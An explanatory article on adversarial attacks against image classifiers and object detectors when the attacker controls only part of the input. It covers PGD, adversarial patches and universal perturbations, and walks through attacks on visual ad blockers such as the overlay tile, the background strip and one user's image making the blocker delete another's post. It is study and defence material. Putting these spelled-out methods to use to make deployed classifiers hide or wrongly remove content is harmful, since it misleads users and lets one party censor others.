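# Adversarial attacks by someone who controls only part of a classifier's input

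## Inputs with several owners, and how one part can affect another

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label for it or for the things in it. The input often has several owners. On a news site, the publisher writes the articles and decides the layout, an advertising network fills the ad slots, and readers post comments and pictures. The browser draws all of this as one image, so a neural network given a screenshot of the page receives a single grid of numbers, with nothing to mark where one party's content ends and another's begins.

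The browser enforces the borders between content from different owners. A publisher cannot alter an ad inside a frame that another site serves, and one user of a social network cannot edit another user's post. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers that work from images of web pages. They pointed out, however, that when the input is the full screenshot, changing one region can alter the output for unchanged regions.

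A composite input is one whose parts come from different parties, such as a street scene with a billboard or a screenshot of an online marketplace with a seller's photo. The attacker considered here owns one part and wants the model to make a mistake about a part that belongs to someone else. Whether the attack works, and over what distance, depends mostly on how the model combines information from different places in the input.

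### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the original form, the alteration is tiny. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes inputs that are nearly indistinguishable from natural ones but that the network misclassifies.

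In training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. To find an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the output worse. Computing it requires the weights, and an attacker who has them is called a white-box attacker. Assuming this access is realistic for an ad blocker, since the software runs on the user's machine and anyone can download and inspect it.

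The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It goes like this:

1. Fix the set of allowed changes, for example "no pixel may move by more than ε", and start from the original image or from a random point inside the set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has left the allowed set, put it back at the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
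5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the best result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the weights and y for the true label, one round is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ].

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead, and the sign of the step flips.

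This search is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed input. In experiments, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points for each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

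### Restricting the attacker to one region

Two masks are enough to describe an attacker with partial control. Let M be a grid of the same size as the image, with 1 at every pixel the attacker can change and 0 everywhere else. This is the controlled region. Let F be a second mask that is 1 on the target region, the part about which the attacker wants a wrong prediction. If x is the image that everyone else's content would produce and z is the attacker's content, the model f receives

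x(1 − M) + zM,

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Outside M the image is x whatever the attacker does. The attack is then to choose

z* = argmin over z of L_F( f( x(1 − M) + zM ) ),

where L_F takes into account only the model's outputs about F, and is small when those outputs are the wrong ones that the attacker wants. Apart from the subscript F, this is the formula that Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, give for patches.

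PGD works here almost unchanged. The attacker updates only z, and the projection clips each value to the range a real pixel can have, usually 0 to 1. A small region whose pixels may take any valid value is an adversarial patch. The attacker can also limit how far each pixel moves if the change needs to go unnoticed. Dropping that limit matters for defence because, as Saha and colleagues observe, many defences assume the attacked image lies close to the original, and an image with a patch in it can be very far from the original in pixel values.

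Attacks differ in how M relates to F. If M covers the whole input, the attack is an ordinary adversarial example. If M contains F, the attack is direct, as when someone puts stickers all over the stop sign that a car should recognise. If M and F share no pixels, the attack is indirect, as when changing the billboard makes the pedestrian disappear from the output.

A model has to use an object's pixels to classify it, so some exposure to direct attacks seems hard to avoid. An indirect attack, by contrast, leaves every pixel of the target unchanged, so any change in the prediction comes from the model's use of information outside the target. How much of that information the model uses is at least partly a design decision.

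### Patches against models with a single output

F is meaningful only if the model has separate outputs for separate regions. An object detector does, since it returns a list of labeled boxes, and so does a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. An image classifier gives one label for the whole picture, so F doesn't apply to it. The first well-known patches attacked image classifiers, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

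In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table next to the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was much more effective than a picture of a real toaster pasted in at the same size. They argued that the patch works because training with one correct label per image forces a network to find the most "salient" item in the frame, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a toaster patch used against a detector or segmentation model to be identified as a toaster and "not to affect other portions of the image."

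A few weeks later Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, got similar effects from a smaller area. Their noise was a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, about 2% of its area, and they placed it near the corners to keep it off the main object. They say Brown's white-box patch needs about 10% of the image to work reliably. In one version the noise could take values that no real pixel can have, which they compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. The other version, which is the relevant one for a web page or a printed sign, used only valid pixel values.

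An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targeted pixels, that produce the attacker's intended wrong output, so it depends on which outputs count as intended. With valid pixel values and test images that weren't used to make the noise, the second version made the target class the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts. The rate falls to 28.3% if the target class must also reach 90% confidence, and rises to 78.9% if any wrong label counts. Success also depended on the choice of target. The "baseball" patch succeeded more than 90% of the time for most kinds of image, while the "volcano" patch seldom exceeded 20%.

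Karmon and colleagues also doubted the salience explanation. They took images containing the noise patch and used gradients to compute which pixels would have to change to restore the original label. If the patch worked by drowning out the rest of the image, most of the change should fall on the patch. In many cases at least half of the change fell outside it, and in some very little fell on the patch.

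These results do not by themselves show an indirect attack, even though the noise was off the main object, because the only output is a label for the whole image, including the patch. For example, a network might give "banana" a raw score of 8 and "toaster" a score of 2. The sticker raises "toaster" to 13 and leaves "banana" at 8. Classifiers usually finish with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of "banana" drops from above 99% to below 1% even though its score has not changed. Lee and Kolter (2019) likewise say in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that the classifier attack works to some extent by placing a high-confidence "deep net toaster" in the image, even if no human would recognise it as one.

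The gradient results in LaVAN hint that more than this may be going on, but a single label isn't enough to confirm it. That would take a model that can detect both the banana and the toaster but misses the banana. Brown's prediction was reasonable given the evidence from classifiers alone, but experiments on detectors, including Lee and Kolter's, contradict it.

### How a single-pass detector produces its boxes

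One way to build a detector is to reuse a classifier. R-CNN generates about 2,000 candidate regions per image, runs a network on each one separately, and then cleans up the results. If the network receives only the pixels inside a region, pixels outside it cannot change the score the network gives that region, though they may still have some influence through the steps that propose regions and rescore boxes.

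A single-pass detector processes the whole image once and outputs all its boxes together. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known family, YOLO, in *You Only Look Once*. The network divides the image into a grid, 7 by 7 in the first version, and each cell detects objects whose centre falls inside it. The network outputs two boxes per cell, so one run produces 98 boxes. Each box has a position, a size and a confidence. The confidence should equal the probability that the box contains an object, times the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The network also outputs class probabilities for each cell, and a box's final score is its confidence times the class probability.

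The original YOLO paper presents it as an advantage that the network "uses features from the entire image to predict each bounding box." YOLO made less than half as many errors in which it mistook background for an object as Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, and Redmon and colleagues credit its use of the whole image. An object's surroundings carry information about it, called context, and a detector that uses this information is both faster and, in this respect, more accurate. It also gives an attacker who controls only the surroundings a possible way to affect how the object is detected.

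Most of the attack literature uses YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), which predicts at three scales, with three boxes per grid position. For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, the grids are 13, 26 and 52 positions wide (review in *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10*, 2024), so the model predicts 3 × (169 + 676 + 2,704) = 10,647 boxes. Nearly all have low confidence. The program discards boxes below a confidence threshold, often 0.5, and removes duplicates, which are boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one too closely.

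Two details of YOLOv3 affect indirect attacks. First, it scores classes with independent yes-or-no classifiers instead of a softmax, so a high score for "toaster" does not by itself lower the score for "banana", even within one box. Second, it computes the horizontal centre of a box as σ(t) + c, where c is the left edge of the cell, t is a network output and σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. The centre therefore always stays within its cell, but the width has no such bound. So an attacker who wants to erase a box over somebody else's content will generally have to change the outputs of cells that lie over that content. Drawing a false box over a neighbour may be easier, since a box centred on the attacker's own region can in principle extend across the border.

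The standard accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 100 (higher is better). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough, commonly by at least 0.5. For each class, the evaluator ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the ranking, computing the share of boxes that are correct at each level of recall (the fraction of true objects found so far). The evaluator averages these shares for each class, then takes the mean over classes to get the mAP.

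The mAP score is an awkward measure of an attack, partly because it depends on the confidence threshold. With no patch, the YOLOv3 that Lee and Kolter used scored 55.4 at a threshold of 0.001 and 40.9 at 0.5. Redmon and Farhadi complain that only the ranking within each class matters, so two detectors with visibly different outputs can both get perfect scores. Saha and colleagues raise the most important objection here, which is that an attacker can lower mAP by producing many false boxes on the patch itself, without disturbing any correct detection elsewhere. A lower mAP therefore does not prove an indirect effect, so they delete false boxes at the patch before computing the score.

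### Receptive fields

An indirect attack is possible only if the attacker's part of the input overlaps the receptive field of the targeted output, which is the part of the input that can influence that output. In a convolutional network, each layer computes every value from a small window of the layer below, so one can work out the receptive field by hand.

Suppose a one-dimensional input passes through three layers, each with a window 3 positions wide that moves one position at a time (stride 1). The output at position 50 depends on positions 49 to 51 of the second layer, which depend on positions 48 to 52 of the first layer, which depend on positions 47 to 53 of the input. The receptive field is therefore 7 positions wide. Position 70 is outside it, so the gradient of output 50 with respect to that position is exactly zero, and an attacker who controls only position 70 cannot change output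 50 with any choice of z.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general rule for the size of a receptive field. Each layer adds its window width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers (the number of positions each moves at a time), and the size is the sum of these plus one. In the example, the size is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 if every layer has stride 1, and 2 + 4 + 8 + 1 = 15 if every layer has stride 2.

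The strides of successive layers multiply, so receptive fields in real networks grow quickly. YOLOv3's coarsest grid has one position for every 32 pixels, and at that point each further layer of width 3 adds 64 pixels to the field. Together, the layers in YOLOv3's feature extractor give a field 725 pixels wide, for an image that is 416 pixels wide, and the detector adds more layers. In the first YOLO, the last two layers are fully connected, so every output can depend on the whole image. Other designs get large fields through pooling, which averages over large areas, or through attention, which lets any position use information from any other.

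An input can lie within an output's receptive field and still have little influence on it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the influence of an input pixel, measured by the gradient, falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve. This is because inputs near the centre have more paths to the output. In the three-layer example, the input at position 50 can reach output 50 along 7 paths through the layers, its neighbours along 6 each, the next pair along 3 each, and the outermost positions, 47 and 53, along only one each. As a network gets deeper, the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the part with appreciable influence grows only with the square root of that number.

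This probably reassures a defender only a little. The bell curve describes how sensitive the output is to small changes under typical conditions, but an attacker can make large changes and search for ones that affect the output. Only a gap between M and the receptive field gives a guarantee.

### One patch for pages the attacker has not seen

In the attacks described so far, the attacker knows x, the content that everybody else supplies. In practice, an ad network prepares an ad before knowing which article will appear next to it, and the owner of a billboard does not know which cars will drive past. Tramèr and colleagues also note that computing a separate perturbation for every combination of ad and website is intractable. The attacker therefore needs one z, computed in advance, that works with many different values of x.

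Ordinary adversarial examples do badly at this. When Karmon and colleagues computed noise for a single image and location, shifting the noise by one pixel restored the correct label.

A universal perturbation is a single change, computed once, that works on many inputs the attacker has not seen. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that such changes exist for image classifiers. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. When the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it, and projects the sum back to the allowed size. It repeats this until the perturbation works on a large enough share of the set. Using 10,000 images, and changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of about 250, they got perturbations that changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7%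 of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. For one network, 500 images, fewer than one per class, were enough to produce a perturbation that worked on over 30% of new images. Some perturbations also worked on other networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed the labels of more than half the images on each of the five other networks they tried.

These perturbations change every pixel, so they are not attacks from one region, but the idea does not depend on changing every pixel. Later attackers mostly use a simpler method. They add up the loss over many training images and run gradient descent on one shared z.

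The second tool is averaging over random transformations, known as expectation over transformation. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted objects that would fool a classifier from many angles and in different light. They maximised the average probability of the intended wrong label over a distribution of rotations, shifts, rescalings, brightness changes and camera noise, rather than its probability for one fixed image. That average can't be computed exactly, so at each step the program applies a random sample of transformations and backpropagates through them to estimate the gradient. For 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier gave the intended wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100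 photographs.

For an attacker on a composite input the two tools amount to one. Other people's content is just one more thing that varies at random, so the attacker averages over it along with everything else:

z* = argmin over z of the average, over x and t, of L_F( f( A(z, x, t) ) ),

where A applies the random transformation t to the patch and pastes it into x. Brown and colleagues had made their toaster patch in this way, with random images, positions, sizes and rotations, and Karmon's transferable noise came from a close variant, with random images and positions only.

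Because the averaging covers only the sampled conditions, a page layout or camera angle unlike any in the training set may defeat the patch. Athalye and colleagues also report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Similarly, changing a single pixel can be enough to alter the label of one small image that the attacker knows exactly, whereas Brown and colleagues needed a patch covering many times that share of the picture to work on any image, at any position.

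## An ad blocker that reads the whole page

Most ad blockers work from filter lists. Volunteers write rules about web addresses and page code, and the blocker removes whatever matches a rule. A website can get its ads past the rules by changing its code without changing what the reader sees. For example, Facebook has to label its ads "Sponsored". Tramèr and colleagues found that it had scattered hidden letters through the label, so copying it from the page gave "SpSonSsoSredS". The volunteers then need a new rule, and Facebook can change its code again.

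A perceptual ad blocker tries to avoid this contest by classifying what appears on the screen. Regulators require that people can recognise an ad as an ad, so a classifier as good as a person should recognise it too, however the site writes its code.

Tramèr and colleagues accept that premise. They object that current classifiers are much worse than a person when someone is trying to fool them, and that an ad blocker is about the worst place to use one. The attacker can take time to prepare an attack, while the blocker has to decide in a fraction of a second on the user's own computer. The blocker's design determines whether one party's content can also affect how another's is classified.

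### Where to cut the page

Perceptual ad blockers differ in what they pass to the classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues sort them into three designs on that basis.

An element-based blocker checks individual items in the page's code, such as images, for signs of advertising. Ad-Highlighter, a browser extension from 2017, searches for the AdChoices logo that many ad networks put on their ads. This method can fail when an image in the code looks different on the screen. Websites often store several pictures in one file and use style rules to show only part of it, and Ad-Highlighter missed two logos that CNN had stored this way.

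A frame-based blocker classifies the rendered content of each iframe, which is a page embedded in another page, usually from a different site. Many ads load in iframes.

A page-based blocker gives a screenshot of the page to an object detector, which returns boxes around the ads. The blocker can then use the browser to find the top element at a given point and delete it, or it can paint over the area. The best-known attempt was Sentinel, from the makers of Adblock Plus. In *Sentinel is Online*, Woolford (2018) announced a neural network that would learn to detect ads visually, and asked users to send in screenshots of their Facebook news feeds to train it.

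A classifier that reads the whole page as a screenshot never uses the page's code, so tricks in the code cannot mislead it about where one element ends and the next begins. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that ad blockers must move towards rendered content to end the contest over page code. But a screenshot of the whole page is a composite input, with content from several parties, whereas an iframe or a single image usually comes from one.

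### Who controls which pixels

The publisher of a page controls its code and styling, but the browser's same-origin policy keeps the publisher out of iframes from other sites. The ad network controls the contents of its own frames, including the AdChoices logo, and advertisers supply the ads. On a social network, users control their posts.

An ad blocker has none of these limits. It can read and change any part of any page the user visits, so anyone who can steer its decisions gains some of that power. This can happen even if the ad blocker doesn't use a neural network. Ad-Highlighter checked suspected Facebook ads by clicking on links with the text "Sponsored" to see where they led. Tramèr and colleagues wrote an ordinary post linking to a web page titled "Sponsored", and the extension clicked on it, so a stranger's post could make other people's browsers send web requests.

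Publishers and ad networks want people to see their ads, or at least to know who is blocking them. To detect ad blockers, about 30% of publishers among the 10,000 most visited sites plant fake ads, called honeypots, and run a script that checks whether they disappear. Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers and ad networks obey advertising law and would rather not harm their readers. They do not assume this of social network users or of advertisers, some of whom have used ad networks to spread malware.

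### The detector and the attacks on it

Sentinel was not public, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a substitute. They chose news sites because it was hard to collect enough Facebook screenshots. One author built the detector and others attacked it, to avoid suspicion that they had designed an easy target.

The training data came from 143 news feeds from the G20 countries. A program used filter lists to find the ads on each page, replaced them with coloured boxes, and filled the boxes with other ads, mostly from an existing collection of about 64,000. This gave 2,901 screenshots for training and 2,684 for evaluation. The network was YOLOv3 with a single class, "ad". Each screenshot is shrunk to 416 by 416 pixels, which gives the usual 10,647 candidate boxes, and the ad blocker keeps those with a confidence above 0.5.

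The detector scored a mean average precision of 90.9 on the evaluation screenshots, and 87.3 on another 50 from ten sites not in the training data. On the 20 screenshots reserved for testing attacks, it found 24 of 30 ads and mistook a stock-price widget and a video for ads. It was accurate enough for attacks on it to be informative.

To hide ads, the attacker minimises

L = Σ max( conf(b) − (τ − κ), 0 ), summed over all 10,647 boxes b,

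where conf(b) is the confidence of box b, τ is the threshold of 0.5 and κ is a safety margin. Suppose κ is 0.1 and three boxes lie over the same ad, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. They add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to the loss, and every box below 0.4 adds nothing. The loss reaches zero only when all three are down to 0.4. Lowering just the strongest would be useless, since the program would then keep the 0.8 box that it had been about to discard as a duplicate.

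For a false detection the attacker instead uses max( τ + κ − conf(b), 0 ), which falls as confidence rises. In both cases the attacker adds up the loss over many screenshots and computes one universal perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues used 200 screenshots for attacks meant to work on any news site and 180 from the BBC for attacks tailored to that site, and tested each kind on 20 others. Most of the changes are tiny because publishers don't want readers to notice them, so they are not adversarial patches, whose pixels may take any value.

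The table sorts the attacks on the page-based detector by how the attacker's region relates to the target.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the detector gets wrong | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's strip, BBC | 40 × 1,020 pixels of background below the ad, by at most 3/255 | The ad | Indirect | Hid the ads on all 20 test pages |
| Social network user's image | The user's own post | Another user's post | Indirect | One demonstration, no success rate |
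| Ad network's mask, BBC | The ad, by at most 4/255 | The same ad | Direct | 95% or 100% |
| Publisher's header, BBC | A band 50 pixels high, by at most 4/255 | The header | Direct | False ad on all 20 test pages |
| Publisher's footer, any news site | A black footer, by at most 32/255 | The footer | Direct | False ad on 19 of 20 pages |
| Publisher's overlay, any news site | Every pixel, by at most 1% of its range | All ads | Whole image | Hid every ad on the 20 test pages |

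The success rate for the ad network's mask is 95% in the results table but 100% in the text of the published paper. An earlier version reports 19 successes in 20, which matches the table. The difference hardly matters here, because the mask hides the ad it lies on and so gives no evidence of influence across a border. The header and footer are honeypots, so the classifier's mistakes on them are also about the attacker's own content.

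The overlay is probably the most powerful attack on the list against an ad blocker. The browser stops a publisher from editing another site's frame but lets the publisher draw on top of it. A publisher can therefore cover the entire page with a picture at 1% opacity that lets clicks through. The reader then sees 0.99 times the original page plus 0.01 times the picture. Tramèr and colleagues needed only a 20-kilobyte tile, repeated across the page, and any publisher could copy it. A different tile made the detector draw boxes that were far too large or miss the real ads, so a user would have to switch the blocker off or put up with broken pages.

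But this publisher controls every pixel, including those in the ad frames. The mask M covers the whole image, so this is an ordinary universal perturbation, not a case of partial control. An ad blocker might also be able to find such overlays and remove them before it takes the screenshot, although according to the paper this would probably only start a new contest, over styling tricks. The strip needs no such tricks, since the publisher changes only its own background.

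### How a strip of background hides an ad

Most BBC articles in the experiment had a banner ad under the page header, with white space below it. The publisher controls the white space but not the banner. If the space is pure white, a limit of 3/255 keeps each colour value between 252 and 255, a change that a reader is very unlikely to notice. The space covers about 2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen. Changing only this space made the detector miss the ads on every test page.

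This is probably because the detector had learned to find ads mainly by what surrounds them. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient of the detector's output with respect to each pixel, took absolute values, blurred the result and laid it over the page as a heat map. The most influential pixels were mostly in the page layout around the ads, and less in the ads' own pictures and text. They describe this as a preliminary look, and the result surprised them because people do not recognise ads this way.

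The heat map is a little circular as an explanation of the strip. It shows where small changes have the largest effect on the output, and an attack that makes small changes by following the gradient will do well there. A failed attack is better evidence. The authors tried to compute one perturbation that an ad network could add to its ads on any news site, and found this hard. They attribute this to the detector's reliance on layout, which varies from site to site and which the ad network does not control. Their ad-network mask worked on the BBC, where the layout stays the same.

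The training data may have encouraged this behavior. The program filled the same slots on the same pages with one ad after another, so the shape and position of a slot were more reliable clues than anything inside it. Detectors of everyday objects also rely on context, to varying degrees.

Sentinel might not have had this weakness. Facebook's layout is nearly the same for ads and posts, so Tramèr and colleagues think a network trained only on Facebook would be unlikely to have learned to rely on layout. The strip's success therefore shows a weakness in their own detector, and how well the strip would work against another page-based blocker depends on what that blocker has learned.

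The experiment also covers only a short distance, because the strip lies directly below the ad. YOLOv3's coarsest grid is 13 cells wide, so one cell corresponds to about 148 pixels across a 1,920-pixel screen, and the strip is close to the ad when measured in grid cells too. The experiment didn't include strips further away, so it doesn't show where the effect stops.

### One user's picture, another user's post

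Tramèr and colleagues call the cross-boundary attack the most severe. In their example, Jerry uploads an image with a small perturbation to Facebook, which shows it next to Tom's harmless post. A blocker similar to Sentinel then draws a box around Tom's post, classifies it as an ad and removes it. Tom's post would disappear from the browser of everyone who uses the blocker and has both posts on the screen.

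Jerry computes the image by maximising the detector's confidence in a box that covers Tom's content. In the notation for partial control, M is Jerry's post, F is Tom's, and the two don't overlap. Facebook doesn't let Jerry edit Tom's post, but the blocker has permission to delete it, and Jerry's image causes the blocker to do so.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the attack to YOLO's use of the full image for every box. They call it an inherent vulnerability of any object detector that is applied to web content and divides the page differently from the browser's security rules. This seems right for YOLOv3, whose receptive field is wider than its input. With a detector like R-CNN, Jerry would probably need a candidate region that includes parts of both posts.

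The evidence is a single picture, though, with no reported success rate, number of attempts, or tests with other neighbours or distances. Jerry's image would also have to work beside posts he has never seen, because Facebook decides which posts appear next to each other, and decides differently for each reader. The strip and the footer show that perturbations can still work when other people's content varies a good deal, but neither is a test of this case. A comment might suit Jerry better, because it stays attached to the post he wants to remove.

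The location of the victim's content may also matter. The footer needed changes of up to 32/255, while the BBC header needed only 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because the detector rarely detects ads at the bottom of a page, though the footer also had to work on every site, which may account for some of the gap. If they are right, an attacker should find it easier to get content blocked when it sits where ads usually appear.

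Tramèr and colleagues did not test whether an ad can do this to the page around it. In their experiments, the ad network perturbs ads only to hide those same ads. But their argument about the architecture implies that it is possible, since the detector receives one grid of pixels and treats pixels from an ad frame the same as pixels from a user's photo. An advertiser might want the blocker to remove a critical article or a competitor's banner. The attack would have no effect if a filter list removed the ad first, because the ad's pixels would never reach the detector. Tramèr and colleagues expect some blockers to run filter lists before the visual classifier.

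### Classifying each piece separately

An obvious remedy is to split the input by owner and classify each piece separately. If the network receives only Tom's post, no change to Jerry's pixels can affect the result. The guarantee comes from what the program gives the network, so it holds even if the network is easy to fool.

*PERCIVAL* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) describes an ad blocker that comes close to this. The blocker runs inside modified versions of Chromium and Brave. It intercepts each image after the browser decodes it and before it appears on the screen, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and classifies it as an ad or not. The network takes up less than 2 megabytes and needs about 11 milliseconds per image. On a test set from news sites, it agreed with EasyList, the most popular filter list, 96.76% of the time. Because the blocker classifies the original image rather than the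 rendered page, a transparent overlay doesn't affect it either.

In their paper's response to the attacks, Din and colleagues deny that one adversarial image can make PERCIVAL block a different, benign one, a claim they attribute to Tramèr and colleagues. They say that one of the supposedly benign images in that test was not benign and the other was blank white space, and that PERCIVAL blocks both anyway. When they replaced these images with ordinary stock photos, PERCIVAL displayed both. PERCIVAL's design supports them on this point, because its network never receives two images at once.

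But separation does not protect against direct attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two frame-based classifiers. One searched each frame for the AdChoices logo, and changes of at most 4/255 hid every ad it had detected. The other judged whether the frame looked like an ad, and changes of at most 2/255 hid every ad it had detected. Tramèr and colleagues also made adversarial ads against PERCIVAL's network. Din and colleagues concede that this attack works, because attackers, like users, have the model on their own machines.

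Din and colleagues propose retraining often. They trained a different network, MobileNetV2, on the same data for nine minutes, and it correctly classified all the adversarial images made for PERCIVAL. Those images did not transfer to the new model, but it may be just as easy to attack with new ones. Tramèr and colleagues had already pointed out that attackers get each new version as soon as users do, and computing new adversarial images for such a small network probably wouldn't take much longer than retraining it. Din and colleagues claim only that frequent updates make evasion more work, which is fair.

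Detecting that someone has tampered with an image would not be enough either. Some attackers want the blocker to miss an ad and others want it to block something harmless, so an adversarial image could be one the blocker should hide or one it should show.

Separation prevents Jerry from getting Tom's post blocked. He can still get his own post blocked, and an ad network can still hide its own ad from the blocker.

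This is only true if the cuts follow the boundaries between owners, which the browser does not always mark. Iframes separate a publisher from an outside ad network, but not Tom from Jerry, whose posts are both part of Facebook's own page. Cutting around each image, as PERCIVAL does, would separate their photos, but then the site's code determines what counts as an image. PERCIVAL ignores images smaller than 100 by 100 pixels to save time, so a site could presumably slice an ad into small tiles that the browser reassembles. Tramèr and colleagues describe this kind of fragmentation as a way past Ad-Highlighter. They also describe a page with thousands of dummy images, which the browser can handle easily but which may overwhelm a classifier that has to process them all. A page-based detector has neither problem, because it processes one screenshot however many elements the page contains.

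The classifier also can't use information outside the piece it receives. Din and colleagues used PERCIVAL on Facebook for 35 days and came across 354 ads. It blocked 70.0% of them, and 78.4% of what it blocked was advertising. It always caught the ads in the right-hand column but had trouble with those in the feed, where an ad looks much like a friend's post. The label "Sponsored" would settle many of these cases, but PERCIVAL never receives it because it is text outside the image. For the same reason, PERCIVAL sometimes removes the picture from an ad and leaves the caption.

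This loss is hard to quantify. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the page-based detector missed 6 of 30 ads, the frame classifier that judged a frame's general appearance missed 21 of 39, and PERCIVAL missed 3 of 33. These numbers don't isolate the effect of context, because the classifiers also differed in architecture and training data, and each was tested on a different set of images.

### Visual ad blocking after Sentinel

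The company behind Adblock Plus, eyeo, tried using YOLO to detect ads in screenshots and discarded the approach, as it explains in *Project Moonshot*, a post about a later machine-learning project. It says such a system was easy to evade and that researchers were already aiming adversarial attacks at visual ad detection. The models were also too heavy to run in a browser in real time, the same picture can be an ad in one place and ordinary content in another, and collecting the data had become a large problem of its own. The post does not name Sentinel, but it describes the same method.

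eyeo switched to the page's HTML code, which it calls much more robust. Tramèr and colleagues would probably disagree. In an early version of their paper, they argue that blockers that ignore visual content are presumably easier to evade without the reader noticing, for instance by moving the ads to another web address. The switch may not remove the problem of mixed ownership either. The company found that the tree structure of the whole page improved its model, and several parties may have contributed to that tree. Their control over it is much less equal, though, because a user who can upload any picture usually can't change much of the code around it.

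Interest in machine learning for ad blocking has since revived, now with language models. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025) reviews the earlier attempts and presents a prototype browser extension that uses a language model. AdGuard's *Google’s Gemini blocked billions of bad ads* (2026) reports that AI was among the main topics at the industry's 2025 developer meeting.

Some of the new tools are visual again, but they classify pieces of the page. The rules in the Chrome Web Store's *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)* apply a vision model to individual images. TheGarageDev's *Minus-v0.1*, a 450-million-parameter model that runs in the browser, classifies pictures as ads or not ads. On web pages, each picture is a screenshot of a single element or iframe. The developer reports that the model caught 98.0% of the ads in a benchmark of 999 images, with 11 false alarms, and that about 90 to 94% of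 what it covered in everyday browsing was advertising. None of these figures comes from a test against an attacker, and anyone can download the model, so the direct attacks of 2018 remain a concern.

Minus also recovers a little of the context lost through separation. It blocks an iframe or an element in an ad slot when the model's ad probability is at least 0.60, but the threshold for a bare image is 0.88. This context comes from the page's code, so a neighbour's pixels don't affect it.

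Nearly half of the web ads in Minus's training data are "native" ads, which often appear as a grid of sponsored links in one box. If a single screenshot captures the whole grid, each advertiser still supplies only part of the image, and one of them could in principle affect whether the blocker covers them all.

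## One patch that makes a detector miss objects across the image

Several groups have tried to build a patch that makes a detector of everyday objects miss every object in the picture, including those far from the patch. These attempts provide better evidence about whether a patch can affect the detection of distant objects than the attacks on the ad blocker, which provide little.

Brown and colleagues expected their toaster patch not to affect the rest of a detector's output, and they seem to have been right about that patch. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted it into a photograph, and the detector Faster R-CNN still recognised everything else in the scene. They then trained a new patch, DPatch, against the detector itself, and reported that a small square in the corner of the image prevented almost all correct detections. A year later, Lee and Kolter pointed out that DPatch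 used pixel values no real image can have, and found an attack that works without such values.

### Two ways to train the patch

A detector's training loss measures how far its output is from the true boxes and labels for each image. Both attacks reuse this loss to train the patch.

Liu and colleagues replace the true list with a false one, ŷ. It has a single entry, a box drawn exactly around the patch, with a label such as "tv". They look for

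z* = argmin over z of the average, over x and t, of L( f( A(z, x, t) ), ŷ ),

where A pastes the patch z into the image x at a position t. If the output matched ŷ perfectly, the detector would report a television in the corner and nothing else. They also made an "untargeted" version. Their formula for it maximises the loss on the true objects, but the training procedure they describe uses the false box again, with the label 0.

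Lee and Kolter keep the true list y and make the detector as wrong about it as possible:

z* = argmax over z of the average, over x and t, of L( f( A(z, x, t) ), y ).

This is ordinary PGD with averaging over random transformations, and each round ends by clipping the patch to the range 0 to 1.

The false list often fails to suppress everything outside the patch, even though it contains nothing else. Lee and Kolter suspect that this is because of how YOLO's loss adds up. For each box on the list, the loss includes errors in the position, size and class of one responsible prediction, in the cell at the centre of the box. The other predictions add to the loss only through their confidence.

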